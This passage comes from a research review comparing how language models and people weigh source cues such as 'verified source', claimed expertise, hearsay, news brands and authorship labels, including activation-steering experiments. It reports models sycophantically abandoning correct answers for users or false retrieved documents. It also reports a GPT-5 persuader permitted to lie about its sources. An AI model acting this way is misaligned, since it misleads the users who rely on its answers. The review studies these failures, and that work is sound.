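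Kumar and Chopra then varied the wording for the five open-weight models. A hedged suggestion always had the least effect and the strongest mention of a verified source always had the most, but the order of the two wordings in between varied. Gemma gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after a hedged suggestion, 21% after an assertive one, 66% after a weaker mention of a verified source, and 67% after the strongest mention.

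Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested 18 smaller models on 19 ways of stating a false fact and found a similar pattern. A statement was more persuasive than average if it began "According to the World Factbook", and less persuasive if it began "My brother believes". But commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and sentences phrased as if an adult were talking to a child were also among the most persuasive, though neither adds credibility. Part of the effect of "verified" may therefore come from the firmness of the statement rather than the trustworthiness of the source.

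### Source deference and sycophancy

A model that follows a wrong source might simply be agreeing with the user who passed it on. Kumar and Chopra tested this by presenting the same wrong answers as the user's own view: "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is [X]." The verified source raised GPT-OSS's rate of wrong answers by 79.3 points, and the user's claim raised it by 20.8. For Grok, the increases were 79.6 and 0.8. But the user's claim had 85% of the source's effect on Qwen3.5 and 75% on OLMo 3.1, and OLMo 2 responded similarly to both.

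The two notes differ in more than who is speaking. The user is only "pretty sure", while the source is "verified", which implies someone has checked the answer. The user also claims expertise, so both notes are credibility appeals. The comparison shows that a claim of outside verification usually outweighs a user's claim of expertise. It doesn't show how strongly models agree with users who claim no expertise.

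#### Removing the internal signal

Kumar and Chopra also looked for the difference inside the models. Each layer of a model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts with a wrong source, subtracted the average for prompts with no source, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a "source direction", v. They built a "user direction" in the same way. To remove a direction, they subtracted the part of the activations h that lies along it:

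h′ = h − (h · v)v

The table shows how each removal changed the rate at which three models followed wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Answer attributed to the source | Answer attributed to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
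| OLMo 3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source direction mainly reduced deference to sources, and removing the user direction mainly reduced agreement with the user. The two effects were only partly separate in OLMo 3.1, because removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. The researchers excluded OLMo 2, where removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to sources just as much. Gemma also followed wrong sources, but its source-related direction did not reliably control its answers.

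The source and user directions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 means identical). Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly encode that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder encodes who. They offer this as an interpretation, and a second test supports it. In the same three models, they shifted the activations for a source note towards those for a user note without changing the text. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between deference to the source and deference to the user, and the opposite shift made models follow the user more.

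Source deference and sycophancy therefore seem to be partly separate problems. Training a model not to give in to users may leave it vulnerable to a false document, which matters for models that search the web. When the researchers put the false endorsement in a retrieved document, removing the source direction still reduced wrong answers by 22 to 31 points in four model families.

In a separate test, removing a more general "authority direction", based on both correct and wrong endorsements, reduced Qwen3.5's rate of following wrong sources on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%, but GPT-OSS's only from 59.9% to 44.0%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests didn't change detectably, though the tests were so small that losses of 6 to 14 points could have gone undetected.

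More importantly, nobody checked whether the altered models still benefited from *correct* sources. A model that ignored every source would also resist false ones, but under the Bayesian rule it would be giving reliable sources too little weight.

### Where models represent credibility

Finding a credibility signal in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model normally uses it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, addressed this by exchanging naturally occurring signals between prompts. They gave small open models false claims in two forms, such as "The grass is definitely purple" and "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." They then swapped the part of the two prompts' activations that lies along an authority direction.

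If that part carried the whole effect, swapping it should make the rumour as persuasive as the confident claim, and vice versa. The swaps reportedly closed 68% of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B, 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30% for OLMo 2 7B, while random swaps had almost no effect. But these figures are the sum of both swaps' effects, so a perfect result would be 200%. On average, each swap closed 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap. That part does influence answers, but most of the effect must come from something else.

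The signal also depends on the task. A direction based on questions about colours closed only 9% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, while a direction based on the materials questions themselves closed 57%. In another test, on facts about states and countries, a direction from one topic distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly on the other. Yet swapping along it at any single layer changed answers by less than 4 points, while the authority wording itself changed them by 45 to 49. A credibility detector could therefore be very accurate without showing what drives the model's answer.

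These prompts change the quality of the source and the certainty of the wording together, as "verified" and "pretty sure" did. But changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" moved Qwen's answers by only about one point, so certainty alone may not explain much.

#### News brands

Some credibility comes from a name the model learned in training. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made screenshots of news articles and changed only the outlet's name at the top. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" The log-odds of "Yes" ranged from 6.32 (a probability of 99.8%) for the *New York Times* to −4.59 (1%) for the *National Enquirer*. Logos without a readable name also produced a wide range of scores.

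This range of about 11 is not comparable with Llama's shift of 7.97 because Liao and Cao asked about the outlet, so its name should dominate the answer. The same problem affects their finding that the brand outweighed the article's content by about 1.8 to 1. A poorly sourced article under a respected name still got a "Yes", but a respected newspaper that prints one bad article may still be a trustworthy source. To show that the brand overrides the evidence, they would need to ask whether the article's claims are true.

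The model's ranking of eight outlets was close to a professional one, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (95% interval 0.26 to 1.00). It made some errors, such as placing the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror* when the professional ratings had the opposite order. Liao and Cao consider most of the model's trust in brands warranted and don't recommend removing it.

The credibility judgment starts to form at layers 19 to 21. Copying activations from a *Daily Mail* page into a *National Enquirer* page made almost no difference in the early layers, but began to transfer the *Mail*'s credibility at those layers. In a second model, the change appeared at about the same relative depth. Adjusting the activations along the credibility direction reduced the brand's advantage over content by 41%, so the model uses this signal at least when someone asks about the source.

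### Facts and hearsay

Expert labels make a claim more credible, while hearsay should make it less credible. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested the effect of hearsay by having a model estimate probabilities in everyday situations instead of giving yes-or-no answers. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang introduced each new fact with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and recorded how far the model's estimate moved in the expected direction.

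All 15 model set-ups moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points when the fact was "learned". In 13 of them, presenting the fact as an anonymous report reliably reduced the movement, by 2.0 to 8.9 points, or about 11% to 37%. An anonymous report therefore usually had most of the effect of an established fact.

Jhang also had the model give five probabilities instead of one, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. The table shows both effects for six set-ups.

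| Model | Movement after a learned fact, one estimate | Change when the fact was hearsay | Change when the model gave five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.0 | −4.8 | −13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | −2.0 | −7.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.6 | −0.9* | −2.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | −5.4 | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | −3.1 | +0.5* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | −4.1 | −3.7 |

(An asterisk marks a change that was not reliably different from zero.)

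For the two smallest models, the answer format mattered about three or four times as much as the source. Asking for five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or below, or 95% or above) in all 15 set-ups. This helps because a model that already reports 100% can't go higher in response to new evidence. But the five-estimate format made most models less responsive to the evidence, so neither format is clearly better.

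Hearsay also raised the share of estimates that moved the wrong way, from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo 2. Jhang concludes that hearsay can change the direction of an update as well as its size. Random variation may explain part of the increase, because noise can more easily reverse smaller movements. When Jhang repeated the same question, OLMo 2's individual estimates differed by 7.7 points on average.

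The dataset records only whether each fact should raise or lower the probability, not by how much. It therefore can't show whether the hearsay discount is too small, and Jhang doesn't claim that it is. People often believe ordinary remarks from strangers, so a discount of 11% to 37% may be about right for a remark about a water festival. To test whether people discount hearsay or defer to experts as much as models do, researchers would have to give both the same cues.

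## The same source cues shown to people and to models

None of the experiments with claimed experts included human participants. Five other projects tested source cues on people, and four of them gave the same cues to models. Models responded more than people to some cues and less to others, and in one experiment they responded in the opposite direction.

### A scientist or a spiritual leader

Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) provide a human baseline. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries vague, profound-sounding statements, each attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. One statement invites the reader to "explore the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". Participants rated each statement's credibility from 1 to 7. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gives average ratings of 4.34 for the scientist and 3.69 for the guru, a difference of about 0.64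 points.

These statements contain no argument to weigh, and probably few readers had a stake in them. Under the elaboration likelihood model, a source's standing should matter most in these conditions. Yet the scientist's name raised ratings by only about a tenth of the scale.

Guan gave the same statements to six models. The model answered as itself in one format and as one of 301 real participants in the other, with the participant's country and religious views included in the prompt. Guan also wrote two equally meaningless statements using physics vocabulary, such as a call to "measure the vacuum itself as an interface between entropy and symmetry". The table shows the scientist's rating minus the spiritual leader's.

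| Judge | Original wording, as a participant | Original wording, as itself | Physics wording, as a participant | Physics wording, as itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.64 | – | Not tested | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.33 | −1.02 | +1.36 | +0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.32 | −0.53 | +0.64 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | −0.84 | −0.92 | +0.33 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.02 | −1.09 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
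| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.05 | −4.60 | +1.30 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.42 | −3.92 | +1.61 | −0.46 |

When the six models answered as participants, four rated the spiritual leader higher and two treated the sources as equal. With the physics wording, all six rated the scientist higher. Most of the change came from the leader's rating, which fell in every combination of model and format. The scientist's rating never rose by more than 0.89 points.

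Guan interprets this as the models matching the source's role to the content, so that they find a spiritual leader credible on faith and empathy but not on entropy. That is a defensible way to judge. The prompt described the scientist as an authority on particle physics, which doesn't obviously qualify him to talk about empathy, so people's preference for him may reflect a general respect for scientists. Because the statements are meaningless, neither source should make them very credible.

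The models differ from people more in the direction of the effect than in its size. Ignoring direction, the gap between the two sources averaged 0.33 points for models answering as participants, about half the human gap. Only GPT-5 had a larger gap than people. The very large gaps for Qwen and Llama when they answered as themselves are harder to interpret, because that format repeated the same four prompts for each type of wording. Both models gave the scientist's original statements the lowest possible rating every time.

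People might also give lower ratings to a guru who talks about renormalization, but no one has tested this. The reversal could depend on these particular texts, since there were only two statements of each kind.

### What an expert's ignorance and track record are worth

Guan also repeated an experiment by Davoodi and Lombrozo on experts who admit they can't explain something. Participants rated their confidence in one of their own scientific or religious beliefs. They then imagined a trusted expert who shared the belief but described how it works as either "unknown" or "a mystery", and rated their confidence again. The models answered as if they were the same participants.

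| Belief and expert's answer | Change in people's confidence | Change in models' confidence (range over six models) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious, "unknown" | −0.61 | −0.63 to −0.12 |
| Religious, "a mystery" | −0.61 | −0.25 to +0.09 |
| Scientific, "unknown" | −1.00 | −1.24 to −0.61 |
| Scientific, "a mystery" | −1.13 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

The models started with about the same confidence as the people they simulated, so the descriptions gave them roughly the right opinions. But on religion, the expert's "a mystery" lowered people's confidence by 0.61 points and barely changed the models'. On science, the models lost about as much confidence as people, or somewhat more. A simulated target can therefore start with the right belief but give a source the wrong weight.

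A third experiment, which had no human participants, tested a kind of credibility that models could check. The prompt included the full records of two fictional villagers who had forecast the state of a river for 20 weeks. One had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models then rated how likely a new forecast was to come true.

If a forecast starts at 50%, a villager who is right 90% of the time should raise it to 90%, and one who is right half the time should leave it unchanged, so the two forecasts should differ by about 40 points. The actual differences ranged from 15.5 points for Llama to 41.1 for Qwen, and four of the six models were below 30. If the forecasts did start near 50%, most models gave too little weight to a proven record.

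Llama's answers also shifted a lot when nine claimed experts agreed. The model may be influenced more by an unproven title than by evidence of reliability, but the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

The forecasters' records on the river also influenced beliefs about other subjects. On hidden natural causes, such as whether a summer fever came from the goat pens, five models gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more than the worse one. GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the record as much weight on these questions as on new river forecasts. That seems like too much weight, since forecasting a river well is weak evidence that someone can trace the cause of a fever.

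The same five models gave the record almost no weight (at most 5.8 points) when the villager blamed spirits instead of goats. The models may have treated spirits as too unlikely for any source to matter. To check, Guan had them answer as lifelong residents of a village where everyone believes in spirits. The gap between natural and spiritual causes remained for four of the five models and disappeared for Qwen.

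### Who wrote the comment

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested authorship labels by asking 505 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 short comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that a fear of snakes has saved many lives in Nepal, so people there should stick to the tradition. The researchers told one group that a human had written all the comments, another that an AI had, a third that a human had with an AI's help, and a fourth that an AI had with a human's help. They told a fifth group nothing about the author. Three models rated the same comments under the same conditions.

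In the table, the gap is the average rating for sound comments minus the average for fallacious ones. A larger gap means the judge penalized fallacies more.

| Stated author | People, sound comments | People, fallacious comments | People, gap | GPT-5.2, gap | Gemini 2.5 Flash, gap | Claude Sonnet 4.5, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.78 |
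| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 0.65 | 1.17 | 0.49 |

People penalized fallacies heavily when they had no information about the author. When they believed that a human had written the comments, alone or with AI help, most of this penalty disappeared. They rated fallacious comments more favorably, while their ratings of sound comments barely changed.

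The label affected people about 3.5 to 7 times as much as it affected the models, as measured by the difference between the largest and smallest gap. That difference was 1.05 points for people, 0.15 for GPT-5.2, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.29 for Claude.

Nahar and colleagues summarize the same contrast with partial eta squared, which was 0.44 for people and below 0.01 for models. These values aren't directly comparable. The published statistics imply that the human analysis used each participant's average ratings, while the model analysis used ratings of individual comments. An average over 16 comments is much less noisy than a single rating, so the same effect would account for a larger share of the variation in the human analysis. The gaps in rating points avoid this problem and still differ clearly between people and models.

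They are less useful for deciding who is better at spotting fallacies. The gaps in the table are estimates from a statistical model. With the simple averages that the researchers report elsewhere, every language model's gap is about 0.55 points larger, although the variation between labels is the same.

#### Did the models ignore the label?

All three models rated sound comments 0.21 to 0.33 points lower when the stated author was an AI instead of a human. In the main analysis, no difference between two labels was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the effect is probably real, because its direction was the same for every model when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to act as an expert in logic. People did not rate sound comments lower when the stated author was an AI, but they did excuse fallacies when the stated author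 was human.

#### Why people were more forgiving

People who saw either of the two human-led labels finished about three minutes sooner than the others. Nahar and colleagues think they read less carefully and relied on the label as a shortcut. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the results for the group that saw no label. Most people would presumably assume that a person wrote an ordinary comment under a news story. If human authorship makes readers lenient, that group should have been lenient too, but it was the strictest.

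The missing information may have made people suspicious. When participants ranked the possible sources by preference, 461 of the 505 put "no source disclosure" last. Alternatively, readers may think about the author only when someone mentions one. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The pattern was almost identical among the 415 people who correctly remembered their label, so misread labels don't explain the result either.

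The effect on beliefs is less certain because participants rated the comments' logic but did not say whether a comment had changed their minds. Gallegos and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effects, while Teigen and colleagues found that labelling could reduce them.

### Credibility labels on headlines

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, tested a cue that should be more informative, an AI system's verdict on whether a political headline is accurate. In their study, 522 people rated the accuracy of headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 244 saw the verdict with each headline, as a label on a scale from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate", and 278 saw no labels. Three models then answered as each participant, using a short description that included the person's politics.

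The researchers applied the same analysis to people and models, so the values of partial eta squared are easier to compare here:

| Judge | Partial eta squared for seeing labels |
|---|---|
| People | about 0.003 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 0.002 |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 0.168 |

Only the smallest model greatly overreacted. But the overall effect is a poor measure of how much the labels influenced people or models. An "Inaccurate" label should lower a rating and an "Accurate" one should raise it, so the changes partly cancel out in the average.

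Hoq and Weninger also calculated the change in ratings for each combination of headline, label and political group. GPT-5.2's changes correlated with people's at 0.861 and were similar in size. Gemma's correlated at 0.851 but were smaller than people's. Llama's correlated at 0.716 and also had a general bias. The large overall effect of labels on Llama's ratings may mean that it raised them after almost any label, rather than that it responded more to the labels' content.

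### Judging someone's character

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, studied something closer to Aristotle's ethos, the speaker's character. They described people who were high or low in competence, benevolence (concern for others' good) and integrity. Five models and 1,000 human participants then made decisions about these people, such as how much money to lend a business owner or how many hours to leave a babysitter with the children. Nobody in these scenarios tries to persuade anyone, so the results concern trust in a person and only indirectly trust in a message.

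Judges scored each trait in a scenario about a senior manager. The table shows the difference in average score between the high and low descriptions.

| Trait | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.58 | 1.57 |
| Benevolence | 3.29 | 1.49 |
| Integrity | 3.22 | 1.28 |

The models' scores differed more than twice as much as people's. When a description presented the manager as competent, the models seem to have taken it at face value, while people were more cautious.

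It's less clear whether models also gave the traits more weight when deciding how far to trust someone. Lerman and Dover conclude that models responded more extremely and more consistently than people. For competence, that was true in some scenarios but not others:

| Decision | Correlation between competence and trust, people | Same correlation, models |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a senior manager | 0.68 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
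| Size of a loan | 0.18 | 0.36 to 0.61 |
| Size of a donation | 0.02 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| Length of a guided trip | 0.47 | 0.40 to 0.61 |
| Hours with a babysitter | 0.48 | 0.60 to 0.86 |

People's trust in the manager followed competence more closely than any model's did. The models' correlations were clearly higher for loans, donations and babysitting, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of a response. Suppose one person would lend a competent owner $2,000 and an incompetent one $1,000, while another would lend $40,000 and $20,000. Both double the loan for competence, but the correlation across them would be weak because they have different ideas of a normal loan. Repeated runs of one model don't vary in this way, which may explain much of the difference in decisions about money. Lerman and Dover acknowledge the mismatch between repeated runs and a sample of different people.

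People's ratings of the three traits also tended to rise and fall together, as if each rater had formed one general impression of the person. Models' ratings of the traits were less closely linked. This resembles the scientist experiment, in which people gave the scientist more credit outside his field and models did not.

Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman, although gender is not evidence of credibility. This was the clearest case of the models giving a cue too much weight. Gender, age and religion had weaker and less consistent effects on people's decisions, but 1,000 participants spread over five scenarios may be too few to detect differences of that size.

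### Credibility appeals in conversation

All of these cues came from experimenters. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) looks at what happens when a persuader tries to build credibility within a conversation. Participants chatted with GPT-5, which argued against their view of claims such as "Social media are making people stupid." They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 at the start, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. GPT-5.1 later scored every message from 0 to 2 for logos, pathos and ethos.

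The researchers used regression to test which appeals were associated with more belief change, adjusting for people's starting beliefs. They repeated the analysis on 750 debates from Salvi and colleagues' DebateGPT dataset.

| Appeal | 32 conversations with GPT-5 | 750 DebateGPT debates |
|---|---|---|
| Logos | −0.091 (p = 0.112) | No reliable effect |
| Pathos | 0.008 (p = 0.877) | No reliable effect |
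| Ethos | −0.097 (p = 0.048) | −0.161 (p = 0.031) |

More ethos was associated with less persuasion in both datasets. The first coefficient appears to be on a belief scale from 0 to 1. If so, conversations with one standard deviation more ethos moved people about 10 points less out of 100. The second coefficient is in log-odds and means that the odds of ending at a higher level of agreement were about 15% lower.

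Neither result is strong on its own, because neither p-value would meet the usual threshold after a correction for testing three appeals. In the smaller sample, the coefficient for logos is almost as negative as the one for ethos, so that sample doesn't show that credibility appeals did worse than logical ones. The agreement between two separate datasets is stronger evidence than either p-value.

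Pathos had no clear effect in either analysis, but it did in a third. In another 84 conversations, all about social media, an algorithm sorted people into two groups. The 44 people in one group shifted by an average of 4 points, and the 40 in the other by 44 points. People whose conversations had one standard deviation more pathos had about twice the odds of being in the high-shift group (coefficient 0.76, p = 0.043). Logos and ethos made no reliable difference. The result fits the idea that emotion persuades people, but it is about as fragile as the ethos result.

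#### Why these are only correlations

Nobody controlled which appeals GPT-5 used. It wrote each message in response to what the person had just said, so the person's reaction could have caused the appeal. GPT-5 may have used more appeals to credibility (ethos) when someone was resisting, in which case ethos would be a sign of resistance. Someone who mentions worries about their children invites an emotional reply and may also be easier to persuade. Adjusting for starting beliefs doesn't remove either problem.

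The regressions average each appeal over the whole conversation, but people in the high-shift group moved mostly at the start and then drifted partly back. Later messages can't have caused the early movement, yet they count towards the average. GPT-5 also had to keep each message to about 300 characters, so a sentence about its own trustworthiness left less room for a reason. A better test would randomly assign the appeal GPT-5 uses in each message.

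Even if ethos did reduce persuasion here, the reason may be specific to AI persuaders. The scoring instructions mainly count attempts to build the speaker's own credibility, and GPT-5 has no career or life experience to draw on. The prompt allowed it to lie, and in one of the paper's examples of ethos, the speaker claims to have heard something from an emergency-room doctor. Anyone who suspected they were talking to a machine might reasonably have trusted it less after such a claim. The paper states in one place that participants knew in advance they would talk to an AI and in another that the researchers revealed this afterwards, so it's unclear how many would have suspected it.

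### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict arises because researchers use "credibility" for very different cues. The table's last column shows whether the evidence supports the claim that models give credibility more weight than people do.

| Cue | People | Models | Do models overweight it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience or citations in ChangeMyView replies | Adding ethos to pathos barely changed acceptance | Acceptance roughly doubled | Weak evidence that they do |
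| Experts who supposedly endorse an answer | Not tested | Large shifts, even towards wrong answers | Unknown without a human comparison |
| Scientist or spiritual leader (Guan) | Prefer the scientist | Prefer whoever fits the content | No; they apply it differently |
| Human or AI author (Nahar and colleagues) | Large effect on fallacies | Small effects | No; people respond more |
| AI verdict on a headline (Hoq and Weninger) | Small overall effect | Similar for two models, huge for a third | Only the smallest model |
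| Description of someone's character (Lerman and Dover) | Cautious trait scores, varied decisions | Extreme trait scores, consistent decisions | Possibly, but consistency may explain it |
| A persuader's claims about itself (Moore and colleagues) | Less belief change | No matching analysis | Unknown |

The teams also used different models, but that can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 was tested in two of these experiments. It responded to verdicts on headlines about as much as people did, but its response to authorship labels was much weaker than theirs. This makes sense, because a verdict from a reasonably accurate system is evidence about whether a headline is true, while knowing that a human wrote a comment is almost no help in judging whether its conclusion follows, especially when the whole argument is available.

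Models may weigh a source by how relevant it seems to the question, while people rely more on a general impression of the source. This could explain why models defer heavily to an expert title, nearly ignore an authorship label, and switch from preferring a spiritual leader to preferring a scientist when the vocabulary changes from faith to entropy.

A source label can seem relevant without being reliable. "Domain expert" and "verified source" sound relevant to any factual question, and anyone can type them. Several models gave up correct answers in favor of a source that the prompt merely called verified, while most gave too little weight to a forecaster whose record they could see. The strongest case that models overweight source cues therefore involves unproven titles, and there are no human data to compare it with.

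The wording of the question may also matter. Nahar and colleagues asked models to judge logic, while the experiments with claimed experts asked for the right answer. A model checking an argument may give little weight to credentials. The ratings of individual fallacies slightly support this, because models rated appeals to authority, which treat an expert's word as proof, as less logical than appeals to nature or tradition. Putting "written by a professor of logic" above the same comments would show whether the cue or the question made the difference.

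So far, the direction of a model's error seems to depend on the cue. Suppose someone tests a badly reasoned message about the speed limit outside a school on simulated readers. If the message is labeled "Written by a human", the simulated readers will probably show little of the leniency that real readers would. If it is labeled "Written by a traffic engineer", they may give it more credit than real readers would, but nobody has yet run that test on both people and models.

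## How the judge's role changes the measured effect

Even when a text has no source label, a model's judgment depends on whether researchers ask it to play the person being persuaded, predict that person's reaction or grade the text. How easy the same model seems to persuade can therefore vary with the role it is given.

### The same model as poster and observer

Chen and colleagues had their eight models judge the ChangeMyView replies again as outside observers. Every model rejected more of the replies that had earned a delta and accepted fewer of those that had not. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed the most:

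| Gemini's role | False negatives (share of all verdicts) | False positives (share of all verdicts) | Accepted, of replies that worked | Accepted, of replies that failed | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 8.0% | 37.6% | 84.0% | 75.2% | 79.6% |
| Observer | 38.2% | 8.6% | 23.6% | 17.2% | 20.4% |

(The last three columns are calculated from the first two, using the fact that half of the replies had worked.)

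Gemini's acceptance rate fell by almost 60 percentage points when it judged as the observer instead of the poster, but its error rate hardly changed (45.6% as the poster, 46.8% as the observer). GLM-4.7, which was already resistant as the poster, gave the same verdict in both roles on 90% of replies, compared with 41% for Gemini.

Chen and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the difference. A model playing the poster tends to give in to the person arguing with it, while an observer is under no such pressure. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) shows that models do respond to this kind of framing. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and then saw another model's reasoning for a different answer. When the reasoning came as a follow-up message from a user, the models adopted the new answer 56.1% of the time. When they saw both answers side by side and had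 to pick the more accurate one, they chose the new answer 43.6% of the time. Seven of the eight models adopted the new answer more often in conversation, most of all Llama-3.3-70B (86.0% against 56.5%). GPT-4o-mini did the reverse (37.6% against 46.1%).

Smaller changes in wording matter too. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that seven models deferred more to an opinion that began "I believe" than to one that began "they believe", by 13.6% on average. That experiment changed who held the opinion, not the model's role. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) replaced "Is this statement correct?" with "Is this speaker correct?", and performance changed by 9.24% on average. GPT-4o-mini became more agreeable, while a small Llama model became too critical.

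Sycophancy is a plausible explanation for the observer results, but they could also reflect expectations about the forum. An observer has to predict what a real forum user did, and most replies on a forum like this probably don't change anyone's mind. A model that accounts for this should usually predict failure. Half of the replies in Chen and colleagues' sample had earned a delta, but the prompt didn't mention that. Adding this fact to the prompt would be an easy way to separate the two explanations. If acceptance stayed low, expectations about the forum would not be the cause.

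### Threshold and discrimination

A judge can go wrong by setting the bar for "persuaded" in the wrong place, or by failing to tell strong messages from weak ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, measures the two problems separately. It uses two rates:

- H, the hit rate, is the share of strong messages that the judge accepts.
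- F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of weak messages that the judge accepts.

The function z turns each rate into a position on a standard normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. Then:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell the messages apart. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting, and a positive c means it leans towards rejecting.

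Suppose three judges each read 100 strong messages and 100 weak ones:

| Judge | Strong messages accepted | Weak messages accepted | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 | 31 | 69% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| B | 93 | 69 | 62% | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Judges B and C are right about equally often, but neither accuracy nor kappa shows that they need different remedies. B can tell the messages apart as well as A can and only needs a higher threshold. Changing C's threshold wouldn't help, because C has trouble telling the messages apart.

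Changing Gemini's role from poster to observer moved c from −0.84 to +0.83 and d′ from 0.31 to 0.23. With about 3,000 replies of each kind, chance could explain the small fall in d′ but not the change in c. The 41% agreement between the two roles is also consistent with a change mainly in c. Gemini accepted 79.6% of replies as the poster and 20.4% as an observer, so its judgments in the two roles could match on at most about 41% of replies, and only if it accepted nothing as an observer that it had rejected as the poster. Almost every reply it accepted as an observer was therefore one it had also accepted as the poster.

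In the earlier comparison of models in the poster role, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.5 and Gemini had slightly different kappas with the real posters, but the same calculation gives them nearly identical d′ values of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.31. A d′ of 0.32 means that a judge shown one successful and one unsuccessful reply would identify the successful one about 59% of the time.

These figures assume that a judge's impressions of strong and weak messages follow two normal curves of equal width, which a single pair of rates isn't enough to test. Noise in the posters' verdicts also lowers d′ for every judge.

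#### What conversation does to the threshold

Kim and Khashabi's results allow a similar calculation, because the new answer was right whenever the model's original answer was wrong. The table shows averages over the eight models, with d′ and c calculated for each model before averaging.

| How the new answer arrived | Adopted when right | Adopted when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the original | 55.7% | 31.1% | 0.68 | +0.19 |
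| User's message with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 0.64 | −0.19 |
| User's message that only asserts the answer | 92.9% | 75.7% | 0.89 | −1.32 |

Conversation made the judge more willing to accept an answer, but left its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones about the same. Bluntly stating "The answer should be C" increased that willingness much more, even though it gave no reason.

Kim and Khashabi conclude instead that assertiveness leads models to change right and wrong answers indiscriminately. For the blunt message, the first column minus the second is about 17 points, one of the smallest differences of any style they tested. But this difference has to shrink as both rates approach 100%. The d′ values don't show that the models discriminated less, although d′ is unstable when a model adopts nearly everything, and it was close to zero for Llama-3.3-70B. The blunt message still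 does more harm to a model that starts with the right answer, because the model gives up that answer three-quarters of the time.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to 14 models that checked answers about images. Adding a plausible explanation to an answer moved the average threshold towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, with no clear change in sensitivity (d′). Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

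#### Did every appeal lose the same amount?

In the observer role, the models' acceptance of replies fell by 23.5 to 26.0 percentage points when the replies contained logos and by 13.9 to 19.7 points when they didn't, depending on the combination of appeals. Chen and colleagues conclude that the change of role did more than uniformly shift the threshold for accepting a reply.

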